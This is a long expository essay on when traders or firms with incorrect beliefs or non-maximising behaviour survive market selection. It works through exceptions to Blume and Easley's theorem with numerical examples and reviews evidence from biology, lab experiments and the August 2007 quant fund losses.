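Under Blume and Easley's theorem, only the traders with the most accurate beliefs survive. The theorem requires that traders be equally patient and maximise ordinary expected utility, that markets be complete, and that total consumption stay within fixed bounds. If one of these conditions fails, a trader with correct beliefs can lose to one with wrong beliefs, usually because the other trader saves more. Kuhle's mechanism, in which a single event kills all the rational agents, is seldom the cause.

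### Unequal patience

Suppose state A again has a probability of 0.6. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95. Another thinks the probability is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.98. Their survival indices are:

correct trader: ln 0.95 − 0 = −0.051

mistaken trader: ln 0.98 − 0.020 = −0.040

The mistaken trader has the higher index, so the correct trader vanishes. If both have logarithmic utility, the correct trader's consumption eventually halves about every 63 periods. The mistaken trader's extra patience would make up for the error in any belief between about 0.48 and 0.71.

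The trader with correct beliefs has made no mistake, but because he cares less about the future, he sells future consumption to consume more now and ends up with little. A patient trader would displace an impatient one in the same way if both knew the odds, or if nothing in the economy were uncertain, so this exception does not depend on shared risk.

### Markets in which nobody can bet against an optimist

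In a complete market, a trader who knows the odds can profit from other people's mistakes by taking the other side of their bets. Blume and Easley constructed an example in which the market offers no such bet. Two traders start with one unit of wealth each and have no later income. They can save only by buying a single asset from a third trader, and the asset always doubles their money. The first trader knows this. The second is always certain that the asset will triple their money next time, even though it never has.

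Both traders have γ = ½ and a discount factor of about 0.354. Traders with these preferences who expect their money to multiply by R save a share R/8 of their wealth. Since the asset in fact doubles whatever they save, their wealth changes as follows:

correct trader: saves 2/8, so wealth is multiplied by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5

optimist: saves 3/8, so wealth is multiplied by 2 × 0.375 = 0.75

The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the correct trader's grows by half each period. After ten periods, the correct trader has 1.7 per cent of their combined wealth. The optimist gets ahead by saving in expectation of a return that fails to arrive every period.

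Blume and Easley admitted that the example is contrived. They fixed the returns first and then looked for payoffs and a seller's income that would produce them. The figures printed in the chapter don't quite produce those returns, though others would. Their point was that the optimist survives only because the market is incomplete. If the traders could buy Arrow securities, the correct trader could sell the optimist claims that pay only if the money triples, and would never have to pay out. In this simple version both traders are certain, so they would want to bet without limit and the market would have no equilibrium. In a more complicated version in Blume and Easley's 2006 paper, both traders consider both states possible, and completing the market makes the optimist vanish.

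The same state occurs in every period of the example, so there is no actual risk, shared or private.

Other economists have found no simple rule for which traders survive in incomplete markets. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay studied a market with only money and one risky asset. In one of their examples, a patient trader with correct beliefs vanishes, and in general beliefs do not determine who vanishes. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, add that such an economy can also cycle, with each trader's consumption repeatedly coming close to zero. They also cite a proof that one can always construct an equilibrium in which a trader with incorrect beliefs survives.

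### Economies that grow

The theorem also requires a ceiling on total consumption, which rules out permanent growth. If total consumption grows at a steady rate g and each trader has a constant γ, Blume and Easley's calculation amounts to a new index:

index in a growing economy = ln β − relative entropy − γ × g

Suppose two traders are equally patient. One has correct beliefs and γ = 2, while the other has γ = 1 and puts the probability of A at 0.5 instead of 0.6. The mistake lowers the second trader's index by 0.020, and the higher γ lowers the first trader's index by an extra g. If the growth rate g is above about 2 per cent a period, the mistaken trader eventually has almost all the consumption. At 3 per cent growth, the correct trader's share of consumption halves about every 140 periods in the long run.

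Economists usually call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley pointed out that the result would be the same in an economy with no uncertainty. A trader with a high γ also dislikes consuming much more in one period than in another. In a growing economy, such a trader borrows from others to consume some of the future wealth now. If the economy shrank steadily, the trader with the higher γ would have the advantage.

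If everyone has the same constant γ, growth affects all the indices equally and accuracy again determines who survives. Hongjun Yan found in 2008 that only one trader survives in an economy of this kind, where traders differ in beliefs, patience and γ. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) extends this result to traders who judge their consumption against other people's. In a growing economy, it finds that the survivor is the less risk-averse trader, after accounting for how the comparison affects attitudes to risk.

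Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) showed in *Market Selection* that mistaken traders can survive even if everyone has the same utility function. As in the proof of the theorem, the ratio of the mistaken trader's marginal utility to the correct trader's grows without limit, but the ratio of the correct trader's consumption to the mistaken trader's need not.

Suppose the mistaken trader's marginal utility is a million times the correct trader's. If both have γ = 2, the correct trader consumes a thousand times as much. If instead each extra unit of consumption divides marginal utility by about 2.7, the correct trader consumes only about 14 units more, which hardly matters if both consume thousands. With this kind of utility, γ rises in proportion to consumption.

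In one of Kogan and colleagues' examples, traders' γ is constant up to one unit of consumption and rises in proportion to consumption above that. The table uses the paper's illustrative values. The economy grows by about 2 per cent a year, and one trader overestimates its growth by 2.5 percentage points. The traders initially split one unit of consumption equally, and the figures are for a typical history.

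| Year | Total consumption | Mistaken trader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 6.5 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 43 | 21% |
| 300 | 277 | 43% |
| 400 | 1,808 | 49% |

The trader with wrong beliefs almost disappears and then recovers, because the trader with correct beliefs becomes too rich to value further consumption much. By year 400, the difference between them is 50 units out of a total of more than 1,800.

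Such extreme preferences are hard to believe. By year 400 both traders have a γ of about 900, so they would give up 0.92 per cent of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 1 per cent. However, Kogan and colleagues showed that a mistaken trader can survive with a slower rise in γ. When beliefs diverge at the same rate as the economy grows, the trader survives if γ rises faster than the logarithm of consumption, and vanishes if it rises more slowly. They also proved that traders whose beliefs keep diverging from the truth vanish if γ has any upper limit or if total consumption stays within bounds.

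### Returns, survival and influence on prices

Economists often cite an earlier paper by De Long and colleagues (1990) as evidence that noise traders survive. In its model, people invest when young and sell when old. The noise traders share a mood that changes unpredictably and moves the price of a risky asset. Rational traders hesitate to bet against this mood because it may become even more extreme before they have to sell. The mispricing therefore lasts, and noise traders who hold more of the risky asset can earn a higher expected return than rational traders.

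The paper shows that noise traders can influence prices for as long as new ones keep arriving. It does not show that they survive, because its model fixes their number in every generation. Their higher expected return does not show this either, since Kelly's gambler could also maximise expected wealth and still go broke. Noise traders influence prices because they share the same mood. Independent errors would largely cancel out in the price, whereas Kuhle's erring agents survive only if their errors are independent.

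In 2006, Kogan and colleagues found that traders can influence prices even after losing almost all their wealth. In their model, nobody consumes anything until a final date. Massari explains that prices in such models can stay wrong if the traders whose wealth is vanishing are overconfident about assets that pay only in extremely unlikely events.

In their 2009 paper, Kogan and colleagues also found that survival and influence on prices are separate when people consume continuously. The survivor's marginal utility determines prices, so a vanishing trader can still affect them if small changes in the survivor's consumption change that marginal utility a lot. Suppose total consumption is 1,000 units and the vanishing trader consumes either one or two, at most 0.2 per cent of the total. If each extra unit the survivor consumes reduces their marginal utility by a factor of 2.7, the survivor's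 marginal utility is 2.7 times as high when the other trader consumes two units as when that trader consumes one.

In their example, the vanishing trader's consumption keeps fluctuating between fixed limits while total consumption grows without limit. The trader absorbs half of a fluctuation that the survivor would otherwise bear alone, which permanently reduces the best reward the market offers for taking risk. This effect requires γ to be unbounded, as does survival in a growing economy. If γ or total consumption stays bounded, a trader whose beliefs keep diverging from the truth also loses all influence on the prices of Arrow securities.

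### Separating attitudes to risk and time

Dindo found that accurate traders win partly because a single number, γ, governs attitudes to both risk and time. Recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989, separate the two. Here γ measures only aversion to risk, while a second number, ψ, measures how readily people postpone consumption when they expect a higher return. Ordinary expected utility with a constant γ is the special case ψ = 1/γ.

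In *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, Borovička (2013, revised 2020) studied two traders with the same recursive preferences but different beliefs about economic growth. Survival depends on how fast each trader's wealth grows when that trader has almost nothing. If each trader's wealth grows faster than the other's when that trader is poor, both survive. A trader who owns nearly everything must hold nearly all the assets, so prices adjust until that trader is willing to hold them. The poor trader is freer to choose what to hold, and can make bets at those prices that are large relative to their wealth.

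QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on the paper, divides the poor trader's advantage into three parts. Let σ be the standard deviation of yearly growth, and let the mistaken trader overestimate growth by ω × σ. When this trader is poor and the rich one has correct beliefs, the parts are:

reward for taking more risk: ω × σ

cost of volatility: −(ω/γ) × (σ + ω/(2γ))

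effect of saving: (ψ − 1) × (ω × σ + ω²/(2γ))

Large swings in returns reduce a trader's log growth. The saving effect depends on the return traders expect, even if they are wrong. If ψ is above one, they save more when they expect a higher return.

The next table applies this to an optimist who overestimates growth by half a percentage point, with σ = 2 per cent, γ = 5 and ψ = 1.5. The figures show how much faster the poor trader's wealth grows than the rich trader's, in percentage points a year.

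| | Optimist poor, correct trader rich | Correct trader poor, optimist rich |
|---|---|---|
| Return on a different portfolio | +0.500 | +0.750 |
| Cost of volatility | −0.225 | −0.025 |
| Saving | +0.563 | +0.063 |
| Total | +0.838 | +0.788 |

When the optimist is poor, they borrow to invest 3.5 times their wealth in the risky asset, and save more in the hope of a high return. When the optimist is rich, the asset is overpriced, so the poor trader with correct beliefs sells it short. Each trader recovers when poor, so both survive. Under ordinary expected utility, γ = 5 would mean ψ = 0.2. The optimist's saving effect would then be −0.9 points and the total −0.625, and the optimist would vanish.

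Two traders with different beliefs can both survive only if γ is greater than 1/ψ, but this condition is not sufficient. In a version of the example with ψ just under 1.5, whoever gets ahead early may take over if γ is below about 0.39, because a trader who has lost most of their wealth makes even riskier bets. The correct trader takes over if γ is between 0.39 and 1.47, and both survive if it is between 1.47 and about 10.7. Above 10.7, the optimist takes over because the reward for holding the risky asset is so large.

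Larger mistakes do not always make survival harder. Borovička found that even a trader with arbitrarily wrong beliefs survives if ψ is greater than 1 + 1/γ, which is 1.2 when γ is 5. The more wrong the trader is, the higher the returns she expects and the more she saves, so she can, in Borovička's phrase, "outsave her extinction". Pessimists can do the same because they expect high returns from selling short.

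Many asset-pricing models use values of γ and ψ at which both traders survive, partly because those values fit observed returns better than ordinary expected utility does. But a good fit is not direct evidence that people save this way. The result also holds without shared risk, when total output is certain and the traders bet on a random signal that affects nothing else.

### Traders who dislike unknown odds

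Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. In one model of it, a trader considers a range of probabilities and judges each portfolio by the least favourable of them. In 2008 Scott Condie asked whether such traders survive alongside expected-utility traders with correct beliefs. Blume and Easley report that the answer depends on whether the economy as a whole faces risk.

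Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6 and the ambiguity-averse trader considers anything from 0.5 to 0.7 possible. If total consumption is the same in both states, this trader can hold a riskless portfolio and decline every bet. The trader then survives but has no influence on prices, which the other trader sets.

Now suppose the harvest is larger in state A than in B, so someone has to bear the risk. If the ambiguity-averse trader still holds a riskless portfolio, the other trader earns the whole reward for bearing the risk and gradually takes over. If the ambiguity-averse trader bears some of the risk, and so consumes more in A, the least favourable probability of A is 0.5. The trader then behaves exactly like someone who believes A's probability is 0.5, and vanishes for the same reason.

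Shared risk therefore determines which traders survive here, but its effect is the opposite of the one in Kuhle's model. It eliminates the traders who depart from expected utility, while expected-utility traders avoid being ruined together because they can share the risk with others and earn a reward for bearing it.

Guerdjikova and Sciubba objected that Condie's ambiguity-averse traders know less than their rivals and always assume the worst. In their own model, all traders have the same information but can differ in how much they dislike ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse trader who cannot avoid ambiguity behaves as if they had slightly wrong beliefs and a different discount factor. The wrong beliefs always reduce the trader's chance of survival, but the change in the discount factor can offset this.

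Whether ambiguity-averse traders survive depends on how their ambiguity aversion changes with wealth. If it becomes stronger as they get poorer, they save more when they are close to losing everything, and can survive and influence prices permanently. If it stays constant in absolute terms, their discount factor does not change, and on average they vanish. Both results require risk to the economy as a whole and odds that traders cannot learn. If the odds are fixed permanently, traders eventually learn them, and their ambiguity aversion stops mattering.

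### Ties and very slow selection

The theorem says that traders with a lower survival index vanish, but it does not say what happens when the highest index belongs to several traders. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility start with equal wealth. One puts the probability of A at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, so they are equally wrong. Each A multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.5, and each B divides it by 1.5:

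ratio of wealth = 1.5^(number of As − number of Bs)

After 100 periods the numbers of As and Bs typically differ by about ten, so one trader has about 58 times as much wealth as the other. The traders keep overtaking each other, though less and less often, and each at times owns nearly everything. The price of A is right only when they are about equally rich, and otherwise stays close to 0.4 or 0.6. The chance that both have at least a tenth of the wealth is 38 per cent after 100 periods and 4 per cent after 10,000.

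Adding a trader who knows the odds does not necessarily correct the price. Suppose the two mistaken traders each have a discount factor of 0.98 and the correct trader has one of 0.960, which gives all three the same survival index. If they start with equal consumption, the correct trader never has more than a third of the total, and reaches a third only when A and B have occurred equally often.

With four or more states, the correct trader can do even worse. The traders' relative wealth then depends on at least three separate differences between counts. Random differences in three or more dimensions tend to drift away from zero and stay away, so the counts may never be nearly equal again. Blume and Easley showed that a trader whose beliefs lie between the others' can then vanish despite having the highest index. Prices may also stay close to the true probabilities for a while but never come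 close to them again after that.

As in Kuhle's model, traders who make different mistakes can outlast one who makes none. But here no event ruins the correct trader, and the result requires the mistaken traders' indices to be exactly equal, since any difference would eventually decide the outcome.

"Eventually" may be a very long time, however. QuantEcon considers a trader who overestimates yearly growth by only 0.2 percentage points, under ordinary preferences that guarantee the trader vanishes. If this trader starts level with one whose beliefs are correct, the correct trader has a 76 per cent chance of being ahead after 200 years and a 94 per cent chance after 1,000 years.

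*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds a similar result for traders who learn. It compares Bayesian traders whose initial assumptions exclude the truth with traders who follow simpler rules for improving on past results. The Bayesians eventually vanish if the simpler rules converge to the truth, but they can keep a large share of the market for some time if their assumptions are nearly right. Relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of a small error, so a trader whose error is ten times smaller lasts about a hundred times as long.

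### When beliefs depend on the market

The theorem assumes that traders' beliefs don't depend on prices, but real traders may suspect that prices reflect information they lack. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Pietro Dindo and Filippo Massari model traders who form their beliefs by averaging their own fixed opinion with the one implied by market prices.

Suppose the probability of A is 0.6, and two traders with logarithmic utility hold opinions of 0.5 and 0.7. Each trader's belief is the average of their own opinion and the price. When the first trader owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.5, so the second trader's belief is close to the true 0.6 and they start to gain wealth. When the second trader is rich, the price is close to 0.7, and the first trader's belief is close to 0.6. Both survive because each is more accurate when poor. If they had ignored the price,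 the trader with the opinion of 0.5 would have taken over.

Dindo and Massari proved that when traders with opposite biases give enough weight to market prices in forming their beliefs, prices become more accurate than any individual opinion. If the traders rely on prices almost completely, prices become almost exactly right. The mistaken traders survive because their errors are in opposite directions. With opinions of 0.5 and 0.55, both on the same side of the truth, the second trader would still win. An equally patient trader who knew the odds and ignored the price would drive out both mistaken traders.

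Beliefs can also affect what happens in the economy. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, gives an example with two consumers. One always gives state 0 a probability of 0.6, and the other always gives state 1 a probability of 0.6. Whichever state is more likely under the market's aggregate belief occurs with probability 0.6, so the richer consumer's belief is correct. If state 0 occurs first, the first consumer has about a 73 per cent chance of ending up with nearly all the wealth. In the remaining cases, the second consumer ends up with nearly all of it, and their initially wrong belief becomes correct.

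*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* starts from the replicator dynamics, which Norman derived from trade. In its model, traders who reason imperfectly can persist, depending on whether they and rational traders help or harm each other's returns and on how their costs and other frictions differ. Blume and Easley had been sceptical of earlier models that began with the replicator dynamics, because the equation describes imitation only under special and unlikely assumptions about what people can observe.

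## What has been observed in organisms, experiments and markets

A varied group may outlast a uniform one even if selection did not produce the variety. In *An empirical test of the bet‐hedging polyandry hypothesis*, Matsumura, Miyatake and Yasui (2021) irradiated 20 per cent of male flour beetles to make them unsuitable mates, then let females mate with one male or several. A female that mates once has a one-in-five chance of getting an unsuitable male. If she mates with three, the chance that all of them are unsuitable is below 1 per cent. The experiment supported the idea that mating with several males protects a female's line from extinction. But the experimenters chose how many mates each female had, so the result does not explain why beetles mate repeatedly in the wild. Each female's risk was also independent of the others', so in a large population the lucky females would make up for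 the unlucky ones.

### Desert plants that hold back seeds

Annual plants in the desert live for one season, and some of their seeds stay dormant even when conditions are good for germination. If a drought then kills all the seedlings, the dormant seeds are still there.

The share of seeds that should stay dormant depends on how much good and bad years differ. Suppose two species each average five seeds per plant, and a dormant seed has a 90 per cent chance of surviving another year. Good and bad years are equally likely. Plants of the first species produce seven seeds in good years and three in bad ones, while those of the second produce ten or none. The first species has the highest log growth rate if all its seeds germinate. The second does best if about 45 per cent germinate, and would die out in the first bad year if all of them did.

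*Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (Venable, 2007) tested this prediction on winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert. The Desert Laboratory's summary of the work, *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, draws on 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. Growing-season rainfall caused most of the variation in the plants' success, but some species were more sensitive to it than others. The species whose success varied most also had the lowest fraction of seeds that germinated.

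Rain is a shared risk, as Kuhle's argument requires, but a single plant, unlike Kuhle's entrepreneurs, can hedge by leaving some seeds that sprout this year and others that sprout later. Venable's result therefore supports the theory of growth under shared risk, but not the claim that only agents who make mistakes survive.

The result also comes from comparing existing species, without observing their germination rates evolve, and the species differ in other relevant ways. For example, according to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, the value of delaying germination depends on how likely buried and freshly produced seeds are to die. Some of the variation in timing also seems to be a response to cues about the coming season, although the cues are not reliable enough to replace hedging.

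### Bacteria that evolved random switching

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, observed a random strategy evolve in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They started 12 lines from the same ancestor and put each through 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. A round ended when some cells formed a new type of colony. The experimenters then moved cells from one such colony to the other kind of broth and discarded everything else, including the common type, however fast it grew.

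At first, a new mutation produced each new colony type. But in two of the 12 lines, a genotype evolved that switched randomly between types. In the one the experimenters studied most closely, genetically identical cells could gain or lose an outer capsule, so they produced both opaque and translucent colonies. When the experimenters excluded one type, the genotype could continue through the other. Both switching genotypes lasted the remaining seven rounds of the experiment. Switching never evolved in the control lines, in which the experimenters always kept the ancestral colony type.

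To find out why switching lasted, Beaumont and colleagues repeated the procedure with one of the switching genotypes but ignored the new colony types it produced by switching. New mutants drove it to extinction every time. This is good evidence that the genotype had persisted because it spread its risks.

The switching genotype first became common because the last of its nine mutations, which caused the switching, also made the bacteria grow faster in still broth than their immediate ancestors. When the experimenters put the same mutation into the original ancestor, it caused switching without the faster growth. When they repeated one round of the experiment, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts that started from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 that started from the original one. Selection for variety could therefore maintain the switching genotype only after earlier mutations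 had made it competitive.

The experiment recreated Kuhle's premise that a shared event leaves no survivors among those who made the wrong choice. Unlike in Kuhle's model, the experimenters always eliminated the common type, so being rare was itself an advantage. They also started each round from a single colony, which protected the switching genotype from competitors. Beaumont and colleagues concluded that without this step, faster-growing genotypes that did not switch would have eliminated the switching genotype.

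Selection doesn't always produce variety where theory predicts it. *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects* describes 60 generations of evolution in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. In one set of populations, the eggs hatched with or without oxygen in an unpredictable order. Mothers could have hedged by randomly varying how much glycogen, an energy store, they put into their eggs. No such strategy evolved, but these populations did not die out.

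Researchers have inferred bet-hedging more often than they have watched it evolve. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that individual fruit flies differ widely in their preferences for light and warmth. They used weather records and a model of survival to argue that these differences may spread risk. They also described the empirical evidence for bet-hedging as scarce.

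### Probability matching in people

Many people match their guesses to the probabilities when always guessing the most likely outcome would do better on average. Rubinstein (2002) asked students to guess the colours of five cards, imagining a prize for each correct guess. Green was the most likely colour for every card, so the best answer was green five times. In one class of 50 students, 42 per cent gave that answer, as did 38 per cent in another class of 74. About 30 per cent matched the odds, guessing two greens and one each of the other three colours.

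Brennan and Lo's model suggests that matching evolved because our ancestors faced shared risks under which it made their lineages grow fastest. In *To maximize or randomize?*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) tested the model on 82 volunteers, later excluding seven for inattention. In each of 200 rounds, the volunteers guessed whether a computer would show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One of the two appeared 70 per cent of the time, and the volunteers had to learn which.

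A correct guess always earned two virtual dollars, worth ten cents in real money. A wrong guess earned nothing in one version of the game and one virtual dollar in the other. If these payments were numbers of offspring, the model would predict matching only in the version where a wrong guess earned nothing. In the other version, a correct guess earned only twice as much as a wrong one, but with odds of 70 to 30 it must earn more than 2.33 times as much for mixing to grow faster.

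Volunteers did randomise more when a wrong guess earned nothing. If payment made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. A simple response to incentives should have produced less randomising in this version, because a correct guess was worth ten cents more than a wrong one, compared with five cents more in the other version. But few volunteers followed the model exactly. Over both versions, the median player guessed correctly 129 times, between the 116 expected from matching the odds and the 140 expected from always choosing the more common picture.

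Each volunteer's pictures were drawn separately, so the risk was private in both versions. Lo and colleagues argued that people have a tendency that evolved under shared risk and still follow it in situations where it no longer helps. That may be true, but an experiment without shared risk cannot show that shared risk is the cause. It is also unclear why losing ten cents should trigger an evolved response to having no offspring.

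Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, found that probability matching is easier to change than an inherited rule would be. In three experiments, they gave people large financial incentives, regular and meaningful feedback, and extensive practice. Many participants ended up choosing the better option almost every time, and all three contributed. Evolution could still have given people an initial tendency to match. But Kuhle's premise that agents never learn is wrong for these participants, and what they learned made them more alike.

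Some explanations of matching do not involve shared risk. One is that people look for patterns in random sequences, which requires them to vary their guesses. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, found that people who matched were more likely to discover a pattern when there was one. In Lo and colleagues' game, 44 per cent of the volunteers said they had found a pattern, although none existed, and these volunteers randomised more. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) instead emphasises that people keep trying the worse option and give too much weight to recent results. These habits could also have evolved, but as ways of learning about the world rather than of spreading a group's risks.

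Probability matching may not be widespread among animals either. Lo and colleagues cite reports of it in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. But *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (2022) compared people with baboons on similar tasks. The baboons maximised throughout, and people matched only in the simplest task, which had two options.

Pattern-seeking also casts doubt on Kuhle's premise that people's errors are independent. About half of Lo and colleagues' volunteers made choices that were significantly correlated over time. One reported usually choosing Pitt, but switching to Jolie after Pitt had appeared at least six times in a row. If a thousand people used this rule while watching the same sequence, they would all switch together, so the group would be no safer than a group of maximisers, even though each person's guesses varied.

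### Do people treat shared risks differently?

A better test of the evolutionary explanation would vary only whether people face a risk together or separately. In 1997 the National Science Foundation gave $20,000 for experiments, based on Robson's work, on how populations choose between shared and private gambles.

Robson's theory predicts that people will dislike shared risks more than private ones, so they should pay more to insure against them. But in *Insurance demand and social comparison* (2014), Friedl, Lima de Miranda and Schmidt found that participants were, on average, willing to pay significantly more to insure against a private risk than a shared one. The researchers attributed this to social comparison, since a loss hurts more if other people have escaped it. The finding may not be robust, because a later experiment found no significant difference between independent and correlated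 risks.

If people do feel this way, they are more likely to fail together, because someone who hates falling behind the neighbours will prefer the risks that the neighbours take. Agents who maximise their expected relative offspring also care about how others are doing, but they prefer risks that others don't take, which makes the group more varied.

People may also fail to notice that risks are connected. In *Correlation neglect in financial decision making*, participants chose portfolios of assets whose returns moved together to different degrees. Many treated the assets as independent or divided their money equally, although a test had confirmed that they understood how the returns were related. The experiment concerned links between assets rather than between investors, but people who overlook links that affect their own money seem unlikely to pay much attention to how their risks are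 linked to other people's.

### Survival against profit in the laboratory

Kuhle treats maximising survival and maximising profit as equivalent. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, studied what people do when the two conflict. Each participant managed a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, and earned only the money they withdrew from it. If the reserve ran out, they went bankrupt. To maximise expected earnings, participants had to withdraw any cash above a certain threshold.

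A higher threshold makes bankruptcy less likely but delays earnings. Suppose a firm's reserve starts at 5 and grows by 1 a period on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the owner discounts future earnings by 10 per cent a period. Expected earnings are highest with a threshold of about 5.7, at which the firm lasts 27 periods on average. Doubling the threshold reduces expected earnings by about 30 per cent but increases the firm's average lifespan to around 570 periods.

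Oprea's participants moved decisively towards the most profitable policy when it also gave a good chance of survival, but persistently kept too much cash when it did not. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this hoarding, because Oprea showed in a supplement that it made their earnings more variable. He concluded that most participants were biased towards survival, and the bias remained when he changed the feedback, the parameters and the description of the task.

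The experiment suggests that some people behave like Kuhle's rational agents and put their own survival ahead of profit. By the standard of expected profit, their behaviour was a mistake. Investors who judged such firms by how long they lasted would favour the ones that hoarded. The argument that selection favours survivors would then count against profit maximisation, even without shared risk.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

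Quantitative equity funds use computer models to buy shares they expect to do well and bet against shares they expect to do badly. Many balance the two sides so that market-wide rises and falls have little effect on them. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds suffered unprecedented losses at the same time. The magazine CFO reported losses ranging from 5 to more than 30 per cent at prominent funds, including some run by Goldman Sachs and Renaissance Technologies.

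The funds kept their positions secret, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. It buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The table shows its daily returns, and how much of $100 would have remained with the basic strategy and with positions four times as large.

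| Day | Return | Basic strategy | Four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | 96.0 | 84.6 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | 93.3 | 74.9 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | 98.8 | 92.6 |

Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral or the fund wanted to reduce its risk. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses. Khandani and Lo inferred this from simulations and fund returns, and they did not identify the fund that sold first.

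In their second paper on the episode (2011), Khandani and Lo dated the selling more precisely. They found signs of a small sell-off on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a larger one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, some market-makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, also withdrew their money. Simulated portfolios based on five common measures of value showed disruption from July until the end of the year, so the trouble continued after Friday's rebound.

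The episode supports Kuhle's premise that skilled investors may make similar choices and lose money together. It also shows how less sophisticated investors can avoid those losses. The US stock market as a whole ended the week slightly higher, so someone who owned a few randomly picked shares might not have noticed anything unusual.

But in Kuhle's portfolio model, the shock comes from outside and would be just as large if only one fund held the market portfolio. In August 2007, the funds' similarity was part of the cause, because when some funds sold, the others lost money. A manager who knew how crowded these positions were would have had a reason to hold something else, but managers could not easily tell because the funds concealed their positions.

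The losses also do not suggest that the industry was close to being wiped out. CFO reported that about 75 per cent of some 2,600 hedge funds of all kinds lost money that August, by about 1.4 per cent on average. These figures cover only funds that reported their results, so they could miss some that closed.

Funds with the same positions could also have very different results. In the simulation, a fund with the larger positions that sold everything on Thursday evening would have permanently lost a quarter of its money. One that could wait until Friday evening would have lost about 7 per cent, and one with the basic strategy about 1 per cent. As with Sharpe's investors, a fund's chance of survival depended on how much it had borrowed and whether its lenders would wait.

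## What selection can justify about assuming rationality

The selection defence combines two claims, which *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) examines separately. The first is that competition drives out firms that do not maximise profit. The second is that in the long run the economy behaves as if every firm maximised profit. Economists who use models of maximising firms need the claim about the economy, and usually infer it from the claim about firms. But an economy in which every surviving firm maximises profit could still produce the wrong mix of goods. Conversely, a market could have accurate prices even if its richest traders were merely lucky.

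### Why profit-maximising firms go bankrupt

Kuhle assumed that the action most likely to keep an agent alive is also the most profitable one. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) showed that survival and profit conflict when a firm pays dividends. In that model, as in Oprea's experiment, the manager decides how much of the firm's fluctuating cash reserve to pay the owners, and the firm goes bankrupt if the reserve runs out.

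Dutta and Radner defined profit as the expected present value of everything the owners take out of the firm. They did not use earnings, because a manager who maximised earnings would never pay the owners anything.

A dollar that the manager pays out is worth one dollar to the owners, but while the reserve is small, a dollar kept in the firm is worth more because it makes bankruptcy less likely. This extra safety matters less as the reserve grows, and at some level, b*, another dollar in the reserve is worth only a dollar. The most profitable policy is therefore to pay out nothing while the reserve is below b* and to pay out any amount above b*.

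Under this policy the reserve never exceeds b*. Each time it reaches b*, there is some chance that a run of losses will use it up before it recovers. The firm faces this risk again and again, so it eventually fails with probability one. Dutta and Radner proved that its expected lifetime is finite, even if the manager can also choose safer or riskier projects.

A firm can avoid certain failure by paying out less than it earns on average. Suppose it earns m a period on average, with variance s, and pays out a steady amount w that is less than m. If its reserve starts at y, then

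chance of never failing = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

The table applies this to the firm used to illustrate Oprea's experiment. The firm starts with a reserve of 5 and earns an average of 1 per period, with a standard deviation of 2. Its owners discount the future by 10 per cent per period.

| Payout rule | Expected present value to owners | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above 5.7 (maximises profit) | 9.3 | 0% |
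| 0.9 a period | 6.4 | 22% |
| 0.8 a period | 6.0 | 39% |
| 0.5 a period | 4.3 | 71% |

Investors would prefer the first firm, but they may still finance others. Dutta and Radner pointed out that firms differ in productivity, and that a very productive firm can offer the market rate of return without maximising profit. If investors put up the reserve of 5 and wanted payments worth at least 5.5, the firms that pay 0.8 and 0.9 could both raise the money.

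Even if new profit maximisers keep entering, their number levels off. Suppose 100 maximisers and ten firms that pay out 0.8 enter every period. The maximisers last 27 periods on average, so about 2,700 are in business at any time. About 40% of the firms that pay out 0.8 never fail, so their number keeps growing. It passes the number of maximisers within 700 periods, and eventually almost none of the surviving firms are maximisers.

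This result does not require shared risk. Unlike Kuhle's maximisers, Dutta and Radner's fail one at a time, because each keeps too little cash.

A firm's bankruptcy is not necessarily bad for its owners, however, because they can invest their past dividends elsewhere. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and R. K. Sundaram in which agents who put survival first come to dominate the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. Whether selection favours profit maximisers can therefore depend on whether we measure their share of firms or their share of wealth.

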